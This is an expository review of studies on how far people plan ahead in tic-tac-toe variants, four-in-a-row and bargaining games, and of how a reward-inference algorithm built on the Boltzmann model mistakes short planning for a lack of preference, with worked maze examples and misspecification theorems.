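In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 121 two-player games related to tic-tac-toe. In 41 of them, players take turns and the first to line up a given number of pieces wins. The boards range from a strip of five squares to a 10 × 10 grid, and a few are infinite. The other 80 games change a rule. In some, for example, diagonal lines don't count. In others, one player places two pieces on the first turn, or the first player to complete a line loses.

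In the main experiment, 302 people played each other live in 40 of these games and in tic-tac-toe. Each person played one match of tic-tac-toe and one match of each of five new games. They had to spend at least five seconds reading the rules, could take as long as they liked to move, and earned 50 cents for every win. Collins and colleagues report 1,808 matches with 9,892 moves, but they seem to have counted each match twice, once for each player, since 302 people playing six games in pairs can produce only about 900 matches.

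Their model, the Intuitive Gamer, considers every legal move and scores it by its immediate effect:

V(s, a) = 2^(n₁) + 2^(n₂) + 2^(1 − ξ)

Here n₁ is the length of the line that the new piece extends, if that line can still win. The second term rewards defence. n₂ is the length of the line the opponent would have made on the same square, minus a half because people tend to favour attack. A winning move adds an extra 1 to n₁, and a move that blocks a win avoids the deduction. The last term favours the middle of the board, since ξ is 0 at the centre and 1 in a corner.

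Suppose the aim is to get four in a row. Completing the line scores 2⁵ = 32, and stopping the opponent from completing one scores 2⁴ = 16. Extending a line from two pieces to three scores 2³ = 8, while stopping the opponent from doing so scores about 5.7. The model chooses moves with the Boltzmann formula, using this score in place of the long-run value Q and setting beta to 1. If the other terms are equal, it extends its own line to three about ten times as often as it stops the opponent from making one. The model therefore adds randomness in the usual way, but its score covers only the current move, not the rest of the game.

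Looking one step ahead can still produce sensible play, because the score also reflects what could happen after that step. A line of three, for example, is worth something only because it may become a line of four.

Collins and colleagues compared the Intuitive Gamer with random play and with an "Expert Gamer" that searches about five moves deep. On average, the Intuitive Gamer assigned people's actual moves about 67% more probability than the Expert Gamer did, and about twice as much as random play did. When the team modelled the moves as a mixture of all three, the Intuitive Gamer was the largest component in 37 of the 41 games and for 259 of the 302 players. The team did not tune its weights to the players' moves, so its better fit did not come from greater flexibility. But on a board with dozens of empty squares, twice the probability of a random guess is still low, and much of what people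 do in a first match remains unpredictable.

Removing either attack or defence from the score made the predictions clearly worse. First-time players pursued the goal they had just read about and assumed their opponent was doing the same.

### Where the one-step model failed

The Intuitive Gamer did comparatively poorly in games where completing a line loses. People playing these games could not use the familiar rule of extending their own lines and blocking the opponent's, and they may have had no other rule ready. It also did less well in tic-tac-toe, which is unsurprising because few adults are new to it.

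Late positions were another exception. The team built a version of the Intuitive Gamer that looks three moves ahead. To score a move, it adds half the score of the player's best follow-up to the move's own score, assuming the opponent makes the highest-scoring reply in between. This version predicted moves slightly worse than the original overall, but the difference largely disappeared near the end of a match. With fewer empty squares, looking ahead takes less work, and players may also try harder when the result is close. One person's planning depth can therefore change within a match, so spotting a threat on the twelfth move after overlooking a similar one on the third doesn't necessarily mean that a player has started to care more about winning.

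Comparing the three-move version with the original Intuitive Gamer is also the fairest test of depth, because the two differ only in how far they look ahead. The Expert Gamer also scores the whole board instead of just the new piece, and it never overlooks a line, although people often do. Its poor performance therefore can't be attributed to depth alone. The three-move version did almost as well as the original. This is good evidence that first-time players rely on goal-directed rules that take little computation, but weaker evidence that they look exactly one move ahead.

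### What people expect from other beginners

A separate group of about 300 people watched recordings of these matches. The video stopped at three points, and viewers divided five clicks among the squares where they thought the player should move next. The Intuitive Gamer's predictions were closest to the viewers' answers. The Expert Gamer's predictions were further from those answers than random play was, partly because they often concentrated on a few strong moves that would not occur to a beginner.

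Viewers had not played the games, and the question asked where the player should move, so their answers mix prediction with advice. Still, they apparently did not expect a beginner to plan deeply, whereas reward inference with the standard Boltzmann model assumes that beginners do.

People can also imagine much more of a game than they use to choose a move. Before playing, 238 other participants read the rules and estimated how likely each side was to win. The Intuitive Gamer model matched these estimates almost as well as the noise in them allowed. It simulated about six whole games, looking one step ahead to choose each move. Simulations that stopped partway fitted about equally well, so it is unclear whether people imagine games all the way to the end. Still, someone might foresee that a game will probably end in a draw without planning their own next two moves.

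Players also wanted more than the bonus. They could offer a draw at any time, and opponents accepted 83 of 142 offers. Players were somewhat more willing to play on in games that other people had rated as fun, even if their chance of winning did not quite justify the extra time. An observer who assumed that players wanted only money would probably misjudge some of these decisions.

### The same kind of game for several hours

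*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied four-in-a-row on the 4 × 9 board. Its model scores a position by counting each player's pairs, threes and fours and checking whose pieces are nearer the centre. It then searches best-first, assuming each side plays its best move.

Suppose Black has two promising moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model first evaluates White's replies to the higher-scoring move. One reply lowers that move's score to 0.3, so the model searches the second move next. The model also drops any move that scores far below the best one available. After each round of search, it may stop at random and choose the move that has the highest score so far.

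The model also makes mistakes because it adds random error to every score, occasionally moves at random, and overlooks some patterns on the board before it starts to search. If it overlooks a line of three, for instance, it may miss a chance to win immediately. Eye movements recorded from ten people supported this last feature. When players missed a move that the model would otherwise have made, they had usually not looked at that square at all.

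Forty people played each other for 50 minutes, and the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to. Its predictions got worse when van Opheusden and colleagues removed either the search or the overlooked patterns. The model also partly predicted how long people took to move and where they looked. Their gaze was related to squares up to seven moves deep in the model's main line of play, most strongly to those in the first few moves.

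### What practice changed

In the learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions totaling three and a half hours. Their average rating rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use. This is a clear but moderate improvement, since a player with a 90-point advantage can expect to score about 63%.

Players' estimated planning depth increased by about a quarter of a step per session, from roughly five steps to six. They also overlooked fewer patterns. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of the 90-point gain to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Changes in how players weighed the patterns lowered the gain by about 7 points, and the remaining roughly 15 points are unexplained. Given the margins of error, planning and attention may have mattered equally. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so they did not plan more deeply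 by taking more time.

For reward inference, attention matters as much as planning depth. A player who fails to block an obvious threat may plan five moves ahead elsewhere on the board. An algorithm that can represent limited planning only as a short horizon has to explain this mistake some other way, perhaps by concluding that the player doesn't mind losing.

The team then analysed games from 1,000 mobile app users, chosen at random from those who had played at least 100 times. Between the first 20 and the last 20 of these 100 games, estimated depth rose by a little under one step, and users again overlooked fewer patterns. Unlike the laboratory participants, they also improved at judging positions, perhaps because they started out worse at it. They played unpaid in their free time, so the effect of practice also occurs outside the laboratory. But people who play a game 100 times probably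 enjoy it more than most, and those who gave up early may have learned differently.

Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the plan-until-habit prediction that people search less deeply as they gain experience. In a small maze, people return to the same cells often enough to learn what each is worth. Four-in-a-row has so many positions that players rarely see the same one twice after the opening, but they can get better at recognising patterns. This makes each position quicker to evaluate and leaves more time to search. Van Opheusden and colleagues found some support for this explanation in a memory test. In one position, trained players correctly reproduced a line of three 84% of the time, compared with 42% for people who had never played.

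### More time, but not better play

Another 30 people had at most 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move, with the limit changing from game to game. Their estimated planning depth was about 0.6 of a step greater with the longest limit than with the shortest. People also planned further ahead when they had more time in the touchscreen experiment and the three-stage choice task.

However, the players with more time did not get better results. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper search. The reason is unclear, but they may have relaxed under less time pressure. The experiment supports using fitted depth to measure how much people compute, but it also shows that deeper planning does not guarantee better moves.

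Conversely, people may improve without planning more deeply. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026), people repeatedly played one of three games in which an obvious move is often a bad one. In a small version of Othello, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. In another game, players place walls to trap a cat, and beginners tend to block the cell nearest to it while leaving exits open elsewhere. The third game is a version of four-in-a-row in which pieces drop down columns.

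The team measured greed by counting how often a player chose something better than the obvious move, using only positions where the obvious move was clearly worse than the best alternative. Players generally became less greedy with experience. According to Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, a Japanese summary of the study, 32 students played 709 matches, or about 22 each. On measures specific to each game, 11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9 players improved.

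These measures show that people chose better moves, but not how they found them. An Othello player who now avoids a trap may have simulated the opponent's reply, or may have learned to keep plenty of moves available, which requires no more look-ahead than choosing the move that flips the most discs. Someone who infers planning depth from good moves alone could conclude that a player is looking further ahead when the player has only learned a better rule.

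### One step or five?

The two large studies disagree partly because they count different things. Van Opheusden and colleagues define depth as the length of the best line of play for both sides under their model, averaged over 5,482 positions. The count includes the opponent's moves, so a depth of five covers three of the player's own moves and two replies. It also covers only that best line, and the model's search may drop other lines after a single move.

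The later steps in that line are also vague. The model adds a random error to each evaluation, and these errors accumulate along a line of play. If the errors are independent and equally large, the uncertainty after five steps is about 2.2 times the uncertainty after one. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret a depth of four to six as a concrete plan for the first few moves and a looser idea of the rest.

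The way the model stops searching probably inflates the estimate further. A person can stop thinking after finding a clearly superior move, but the model stops at random and often keeps searching without changing its choice. When the team added a rule for stopping early, the estimated depth fell. The size of the drop depends on how sure players must be before they stop, which can't be determined from their choices. Estimated depth increased with practice under a range of assumptions about this threshold, so the increase is more trustworthy than the estimated depth of five.

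These points explain only part of the difference between the two studies' findings. Van Opheusden and colleagues also tested a version of their model without a search tree, which scores the positions one move ahead and picks the best. This version resembles the Intuitive Gamer, and it predicted their participants' moves worse than the full model did. Collins and colleagues found that a one-step model predicted their participants' moves better than deeper search did. The two groups of players therefore probably differed in how they planned, not just in how researchers measured their planning. Money is unlikely to explain the difference, because Collins and colleagues paid for wins, while van Opheusden and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of how well participants played.

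Experience is the most plausible explanation, although the evidence is incomplete. The estimated depth was already about five in the first session of the learning experiment, and four more sessions added only one step. If people start out planning one step ahead, most of the increase must happen within the first half hour of play. Players could learn a lot from losing their first few matches. But each laboratory estimate combines a whole session, and each app estimate combines 20 games, so they would not show a rapid early change.

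It is also possible that first-time players look several moves ahead but make many mistakes along the way. The Expert Gamer could not test this idea properly because its model had no way to overlook a line. A better test would fit van Opheusden and colleagues' full model to people's first matches, then follow the same people through their second, fifth and twentieth. The app data contain games from more than 1.2 million users, which might be enough even though a single match provides little information about any one player.

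Until someone runs such a test, it would be a mistake to use a depth of one or five from these studies in a different model, because the number is meaningful only with the scoring rule, errors and stopping rule that produced it.

### Learning to reason from the end

Some games have a simple solution that people can find by working backwards from the end, a method economists call backward induction. In the Game of 21, two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 18 is certain to win, because the opponent can reach only 19 or 20. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 15 can reach 18 on their next turn, and so on down to 3. The second player can therefore always win by bringing the total to a multiple of three on every turn. A player who searched forwards instead would have to consider 17,711 possible sequences of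 moves.

Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues used this game in a 2010 experiment, and Uri Gneezy and colleagues studied similar "race" games the same year. Most players discovered the solution only after losing. In Gneezy and colleagues' experiment, players tended to learn the critical positions nearest the end first. Dufwenberg and colleagues found that people did better at the Game of 21 if they had first played a shorter version that ends at 6.

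Someone who plans three steps ahead, counting the opponent's reply, will find the winning move when the total is 16 or 17. When the total is 4 or 5, every move looks equally good to them. A mistake at either stage turns a certain win into a loss against a perfect opponent. If people's error rate depended only on how much a mistake would hurt a perfect player, it would be the same at both stages. A short planning horizon explains why beginners play almost at random at the start and well at the end.

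In bargaining games, people may also depart from the backward solution because they care about fairness. In a 2002 experiment, Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues had pairs of people divide $5. If the second player rejected the first player's offer, the sum shrank to $2.50 and the second player made an offer. If the first player rejected that, the sum shrank to $1.25 and the first player made a final offer. If the second player rejected the final offer, both got nothing.

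Suppose both players want only money. In the last round, the first player can keep almost all of the $1.25. The second player must therefore offer about $1.25 in the middle round and can keep the other $1.25. So the first player can open by offering about $1.25 and keep $3.75. Actual opening offers averaged around $2.10.

To find out why, the researchers hid the three sums in boxes on a screen, which participants could open with a mouse. People looked mostly at the first sum and sometimes made an offer without checking the later ones. Someone reasoning backwards would have started with the last box. To remove fairness as a motive, the researchers also had participants bargain with a computer that they knew was programmed to maximise its own earnings. Offers fell, but only to about $1.85. After instruction in backward induction, participants' offers to the computer dropped to nearly $1.25.

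Much of the apparent generosity therefore came from players not looking ahead. An algorithm that assumed full planning would have attributed the entire 85-cent difference between the usual offer and the backward-induction solution to a preference for sharing.

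## How the Boltzmann model turns short planning into a false preference

We can calculate this kind of mistake exactly in the junction maze, where a reward of 2 lies two steps to the left, a reward of 10 lies six steps to the right, and a visitor can have only one. Suppose an observer knows that the visitor values the near reward at 2 but is unsure whether they value the far one at 10, which is the truth, or at 0. The observer ignores discounting, uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and sees the visitor turn left.

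P(left | far reward worth 10) = e² / (e² + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.00034

P(left | far reward worth 0) = e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88

A left turn is about 2,600 times as likely from someone who doesn't want the far reward as from someone who does. After seeing the visitor turn left, an observer who started out undecided is 99.96% sure of the false answer, that the visitor doesn't want the far reward. Even an observer who started out 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth would find the false answer more likely.

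Now suppose the observer knows that the visitor has a planning depth of 3 and so values the right arm at 0, whatever is at the end. The visitor turns left with probability 0.88 in either case, so the observer learns nothing about the far reward.

| Value of the far reward to the visitor | Chance of a left turn, Boltzmann model | Chance of a left turn, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
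| 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.00034 | 0.88 |

With more candidate values to choose from, the observer would conclude that the far reward is worth no more than about 2. A left turn does little to distinguish between values from 0 to 2, but it is strong evidence against much higher values.

In the Boltzmann model, mistakes become exponentially rarer as the loss from them grows. A bounded planner's mistakes depend on where the rewards are, so the planner can reliably pass up a distant reward, however much they value it. The model's error is therefore greatest when the reward passed up is largest. If the far reward were worth 20, a single left turn would multiply the odds in favor of the false answer by about 58 million.

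The error does harm once someone acts on it. A guide who has concluded that the visitor doesn't want the far reward will lead them to the smaller one, even in a maze where both are two steps away and the visitor would have taken the larger reward of 10 on their own.

### Why more visits don't help

Random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, but a planning limit pushes every choice at this junction in the same direction. A depth-3 visitor with β = 1 turns right about once in eight visits. Each right turn shifts the odds towards the true answer by a factor of 8.4, which does little to offset the left turns. After nine left turns and one right turn, the odds favour the false answer by about 10³⁰ to 1.

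The observer would also see no sign at this junction that the model is wrong, because someone who plans over the whole maze and values the far reward at 0 turns left 88% of the time, exactly as often as a depth-3 visitor who values it at 10. Watching a thousand newcomers once each, instead of one newcomer a thousand times, would not reveal the error if they all share the same planning limit.

A maze with both rewards two steps away would help. The visitor would almost always choose the 10, and each such choice would favour the truth by 8.4 to 1. But the observer would need four of these choices to outweigh one left turn in the original maze, because under the Boltzmann model, a mistake that loses a lot of reward is much stronger evidence than a good decision.

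In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans gave an early example of the same problem. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working on it takes 1 unit of effort, and the reward is very slightly smaller if she finishes later. If she were fully rational, she would do the task on the first day or not at all. Alice cares about the task but puts it off until the last day.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated an algorithm that estimated from Alice's choices how much she valued the task and how noisy those choices were. After she had waited six days, the algorithm assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished it on the ninth day, the estimate jumped back almost to where it had started, because the algorithm could explain the whole record only by treating her choices as very noisy. Another version, which allowed for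 hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give special weight to immediate costs and rewards, never assigned a high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort.

Alice procrastinates, which is different from failing to look ahead, but the inference goes wrong in a similar way. Up to the eighth day, she behaves consistently, and the algorithm infers with confidence, but wrongly, that she is indifferent. Once she does something that indifference can't explain, the algorithm discards most of the information it could have used.

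Steinhardt and Evans also explain why a model can predict someone's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they want. Suppose a person spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could do better, but a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%. An algorithm that selects models by predictive accuracy would then choose the one with the wrong preference.

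### Tests on simulated people

In 2021, Chan and colleagues used simulated people to measure how much a wrong model of planning damages reward inference. With real people, they would have had no independent way to check the inferred rewards, since nobody can directly observe what a person wants.

One of their simulated people, like the depth-3 visitor, counts only the rewards from the next h steps. Others discount future rewards too steeply, overestimate their control over events or are too optimistic. The simulated people acted in small random decision problems with ten states, on a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes, and in a driving simulator. In each setting the algorithm started with a list of possible rewards, and Chan and colleagues scored it by how much probability it gave to the true one.

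When the algorithm wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In the junction maze, for example, the undecided observer gave the truth a probability of 50% before the left turn and 0.04% afterwards. In one of the grids, a person who could look at most four steps ahead saw only the reward at the bottom and went for it. The Boltzmann model could explain that route only if the reward at the top was not much better.

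Using the wrong model made far more difference than which bias the person had. But the algorithm often improved on the Boltzmann model even when it assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength. It also did better when it assumed steep discounting for a person with a short horizon, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues proved that these are different ways of choosing, but a model of either one allows for the possibility that a distant reward had little influence on the person.

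A similar calculation for the junction maze suggests why even a rough correction can help a lot. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the visitor plans to a depth of 3 and a 90% chance that they plan over the whole maze. If the far reward is worth 10, the probability of a left turn is now 0.9 × 0.00034 + 0.1 × 0.88, or about 0.088. The turn shifts the odds towards the false answer by 10 to 1 instead of 2,600 to 1. Further left turns barely change the odds, because the observer can attribute all of them to the same short horizon. The observer still favours the false answer but is no longer nearly certain of it.

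### What a short-sighted person can reveal

Chan and colleagues also found that a short-sighted person can reveal more about their preferences than a perfect planner, if the algorithm models them correctly. On the icy grid, one simulated person valued the farther reward at 4 and the closer one at 1, while another valued them at 4 and 0. A perfect planner makes the detour to the farther reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell the two people apart. Someone who looks five steps ahead goes for the closer reward if it is worth anything to them, so their choice shows whether they value it.

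The driving simulator had four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Without data on the driver's behaviour, the algorithm would give the true reward a probability of 25%. The table converts the algorithm's average score with that data into a typical probability. A separate method produced a single best estimate of the reward. The last column shows how closely that estimate matched the truth, where 1 means the driver's concerns were weighted in the right proportions.

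| Driver's planning horizon | Typical probability given to the true reward | Match of the single best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 25% | 0.350 |

Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed. Drivers with shorter horizons did the same if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The algorithm could therefore infer how much drivers cared about speed only from the worse, short-horizon driving.

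This benefit depends on knowing the person's horizon. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that although a rough model may be enough to improve on the Boltzmann assumption, learning more from a biased person than from a rational one requires a precise model. A short planner's choices also reveal more about some rewards than others. In the junction maze, a depth-3 visitor's choices show how much they want the near reward but not the far one, however many times they visit.

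### Can a better beta fix the problem?

Beta is the only part of the Boltzmann model that represents mistakes, so researchers have tried estimating it for each situation. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a known goal and found the beta that best explained how they pursued it. They then used that beta to infer an unknown reward from the same people's behavior. In simulated grids, the fitted beta clearly outperformed a default of 1 when the simulated people were very noisy. They report that fitting beta also helped when people had systematic biases, both in simulations and in a user study.

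Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. The true reward remains among the best explanations of a person's best choice at any β, but the probability it gives to a worse choice falls exponentially as β rises. In the junction maze, when the far reward is worth 10, the probability of a left turn is about 1 in 56 with β = 0.5, 1 in 3,000 with β = 1 and 1 in 9 million with β = 2. A low β keeps the observer from becoming too confident, which may be why fitting β helps even when people's errors are not random.

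However, it does not make the observer lean towards the truth. Suppose an observer has seen nine left turns and one right turn, and chooses the best β separately for each candidate reward. If the far reward is worth 10, the best fit is β = 0, which means choosing at random. If it is worth 0, a β of about 1.1 matches the observed share of left turns. The observed turns are still about 40 times as likely under the false value as under the true one, and more visits in the same proportion would increase that ratio.

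Calibrating beta with known rewards has a related difficulty, because no single beta describes someone who is reliable over three steps and unreliable over six. The result therefore depends on the maze. Suppose the observer calibrates in a maze where both rewards are two steps away. The visitor chooses well there, so the observer settles on a beta of around 1 and then makes the original error in the junction maze. The visitor mostly makes the worse choice in that maze, so calibrating there gives a best fit of beta = 0. The observer then avoids the false conclusion but can't learn anything from the visitor's choices.

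Ghosal and colleagues also found that when people act very poorly, asking which of two complete routes they prefer can be more informative than watching them find a route themselves. Asking for a preference could help with newcomers to a maze, because they can compare two routes without having to search for one.

Correcting beta alone also can't fix a preference that the algorithm has inferred backwards because of a planning error. Beta has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, so using the wrong beta just rescales the inferred reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Rescaling can make preferences look stronger or weaker, but it can't reverse them.

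*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a separate beta each time a person compares a chatbot's answers. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. A higher estimate lowers the beta for that choice, so the choice affects training less.

To test the method, the researchers simulated people who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Models trained on these choices with a fixed beta gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time, whether beta was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. With a separate beta for each choice, accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 42.4% before this training. But the method depends on recognising the bias. For the four types of bias that the judge identified little better than chance, accuracy improved by at most one percentage point.

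Every fixed value of beta failed, as expected if beta only rescales preferences. Varying beta worked, but this may be harder to repeat in a maze. The test questions had correct answers that didn't depend on what the person wanted, so the judge could recognise a mistake. At the junction, a left turn is a mistake only if the visitor values the far reward more, which is what the observer is trying to find out. A judge could still lower beta wherever an important reward is many steps away, but would need a theory of how far people look ahead.

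### How much error can reward inference tolerate?

These examples could be unusual, but *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines in general how wrong a model of human choice can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. It proves that, with unlimited data, an algorithm using the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to find a reward with the same best policies as the true reward only if the person takes the best actions most often in every state. The errors need not follow the Boltzmann formula, so someone who takes the best action 60% of the time in every state would meet this condition whatever the pattern of their errors. The depth-3 visitor does not meet it, because their most likely action at the junction is the wrong one.

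Recovering how the person would rank every possible policy is harder than identifying the best one. Skalse and Abate showed that the Boltzmann model guarantees the correct ranking only if it has no errors other than a wrong value of beta.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they have almost nothing in common. If the algorithm assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of what the actions do, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward will differ from the true one by less than 0.5.

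An observer who is wrong about a walker's discount factor by 0.01 can confuse rewards that favour opposite routes. Suppose the walker can go straight to the exit or pass through a middle cell on the way. The first step of the longer route gives a reward of 5 and every other step gives 0, so the walker takes the longer route. Now suppose the first step gives 905 instead, and the next step carries a penalty of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty counts as 900 at the start, so the longer route is still worth 5 and the walker behaves exactly as before. With a factor of 0.91, the penalty counts as 910 and the longer route is worth −5, so the walker would go straight to the exit.

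The problem with dynamics is similar. Suppose a step on ice goes straight 80% of the time and slips otherwise. Adding 100 to the reward for going straight and subtracting 400 from the reward for slipping leaves the average reward unchanged, because 0.8 × 100 equals 0.2 × 400. Someone who thinks the step goes straight 90% of the time would expect an average gain of 50. This could affect inferences about newcomers, who may misjudge how slippery the ice is.

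These theorems describe the worst case. They show that almost correct assumptions do not guarantee an almost correct answer, but not how often the answer will be badly wrong. The walker example needs a bonus of 900 and a penalty of 1,000 to hide a difference of 5, and an observer could reasonably consider such rewards unlikely. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards may remove the problem. For example, if only one move in the whole task is rewarded, a wrong discount factor does not change which policies are best. The theorems also concern ordinary exponential discounting. A fixed planning horizon is a different kind of error, and the condition on the person's most likely action applies to it more directly.

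Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They first showed that a tiny error in the model can lead to a huge error in the reward if the person's behaviour is peculiar at exactly the actions that the algorithm happens to observe. They consider such coincidences unlikely. Under further assumptions, they proved that

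average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

Divergence here measures how much the model's choice probabilities differ from the person's in the states the person visits. It is zero if they are the same. The constant c depends on how sharply behaviour changes with the reward. If the assumptions hold, improving the model of the person lowers the limit on the error in the inferred reward.

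The main assumption is a smoothness condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this rule, but many biases appeared to satisfy it in their experiments. In simulated grids and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They found the same with a bias derived from real people's play in that game.

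This reassurance applies to small errors in the model, but short planning can be a large error. At the junction, the divergence between the depth-3 visitor and the Boltzmann model with the true rewards is about 6.7. If the visitor planned over the whole maze and the observer's only mistake was to assume β = 1 when the true value was 0.9, the divergence would be about 0.0002. Hong and colleagues also represent myopia as a lower discount factor, not as a search that stops after a few steps.

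Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' hopeful result assumes that only one reward best fits the data, which is rarely true in practice. They also reject its measure of error, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. The two groups are partly answering different questions, since Hong and colleagues put an upper limit on the average error under favourable conditions, while Skalse and Abate ask what an algorithm can guarantee without those conditions.

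### A driver who overlooks the ice

In the junction maze, the false preference explains the visitor's behaviour perfectly. Reward inference failed more visibly in a simulation that Banerjee and colleagues published in October 2025. Their driver crosses a grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice that make the car slip sideways 40% of the time. Before each trip, the driver forms a simplified picture of the road, as in Ho and colleagues' theory of construals, and tends to leave out the ice.

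The researchers generated 100 trips and gave them to a standard inference method that assumed the driver had noticed everything. To make the inference easier, they also supplied the true reward for reaching the goal and the true penalties for hitting cones and cars. The method then had to fit the driving by adjusting beta, the rate of purely random moves, the discount factor and extra rewards for driving on ice.

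Even with these adjustments, the fitted model drove differently from the original driver. The original driver crossed both patches of ice between the cones about equally often, whereas the fitted model crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted model was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A bonus for ice can make an attentive driver seek it out, but the original driver neither sought nor avoided ice that was missing from their plan.

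Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show that such a failure is possible, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is. The method was also limited to adding rewards for ice. Skalse and Abate (2022) note that if a person takes every available action some of the time, the Boltzmann model can reproduce their choice probabilities in each state with some reward. A more flexible method might therefore have matched the driver's average behaviour on each square, but only by attributing to the driver false preferences about particular patches of ice. The simpler method's poor fit was at least a sign that something was wrong.

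So far, the effect looks less dramatic in real behaviour. Kim and colleagues compared standard inference with a method that allows people's foresight to be limited and to change from moment to moment, using data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. On trips not used to fit the methods, the limited-foresight method correctly predicted 65% of actions in the road-crossing task, compared with 55% for standard inference, and 72% in the driving game, compared with 63%.

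Yet the two methods inferred consistent rewards, possibly because most of the dangers in these games were only seconds away, so people could account for them despite their short horizons. The new method also learns an estimate of what lies beyond the horizon instead of assigning it zero, which makes the kind of error in the junction maze less likely. Nobody knows exactly what the participants wanted, so the methods may have agreed because both were right or because both made the same mistake.

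## Telling preferences apart from planning limits, false beliefs and learning

When someone passes up a large reward, they may not have wanted it, or they may have failed to plan for it. Watching them for longer may not show which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation does not reveal what they want. The observer also has to assume something about how the person chooses.

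### Any preference can fit any behaviour

In this argument, a person consists of a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's planning depth, habits and mistakes. For example, the depth-3 visitor to the junction maze has a reward of 2 for the near prize and 10 for the far one, and a planner that adds up the rewards from the next three steps and ignores any after that.

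Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the person's whole policy, so the observer can already predict every move. The observer must still split the policy into a reward and a planner. Their first theorem is that, for any reward, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward and always makes the moves the person makes. A left turn at the junction is therefore compatible with a far prize worth 0, 10 or a million.

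This ambiguity is worse than the familiar one in inverse reinforcement learning. If people planned perfectly, watching them in enough different mazes would remove most of the doubt about their rewards. But if we assume nothing about how people plan, more mazes don't help, because they could plan differently in each one.

The ambiguity also matters to anyone trying to help. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

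### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Consider a visitor who turns left in the junction maze but takes the larger prize when both are close. Each row of this table explains all of their moves:

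| What the visitor wants | How the visitor plans |
|---|---|
| Both prizes, especially the far one | Looks three steps ahead and takes the best option |
| Nothing | Makes the same moves whatever they want |
| To make exactly the moves they make | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid both prizes, especially the far one | Looks three steps ahead and takes the worst option |

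Every pair contains enough information to generate the visitor's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A programmer could build the second and third explanations by adding a few instructions to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth is the first with two minus signs added, so those two are about equally simple. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the visitor likes the prizes or hates them.

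In this maze, the true explanation is also short, so the four are roughly tied. Armstrong and Mindermann expect simplicity to do worse with real people, because a reasonable account of human biases needs so much detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such an account contains more information than the behaviour alone, a preference for simpler explanations counts against it. They argue for this last step but call it a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable account.

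A program's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the true pair is very short. The argument therefore applies only to languages in which basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, take little code. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

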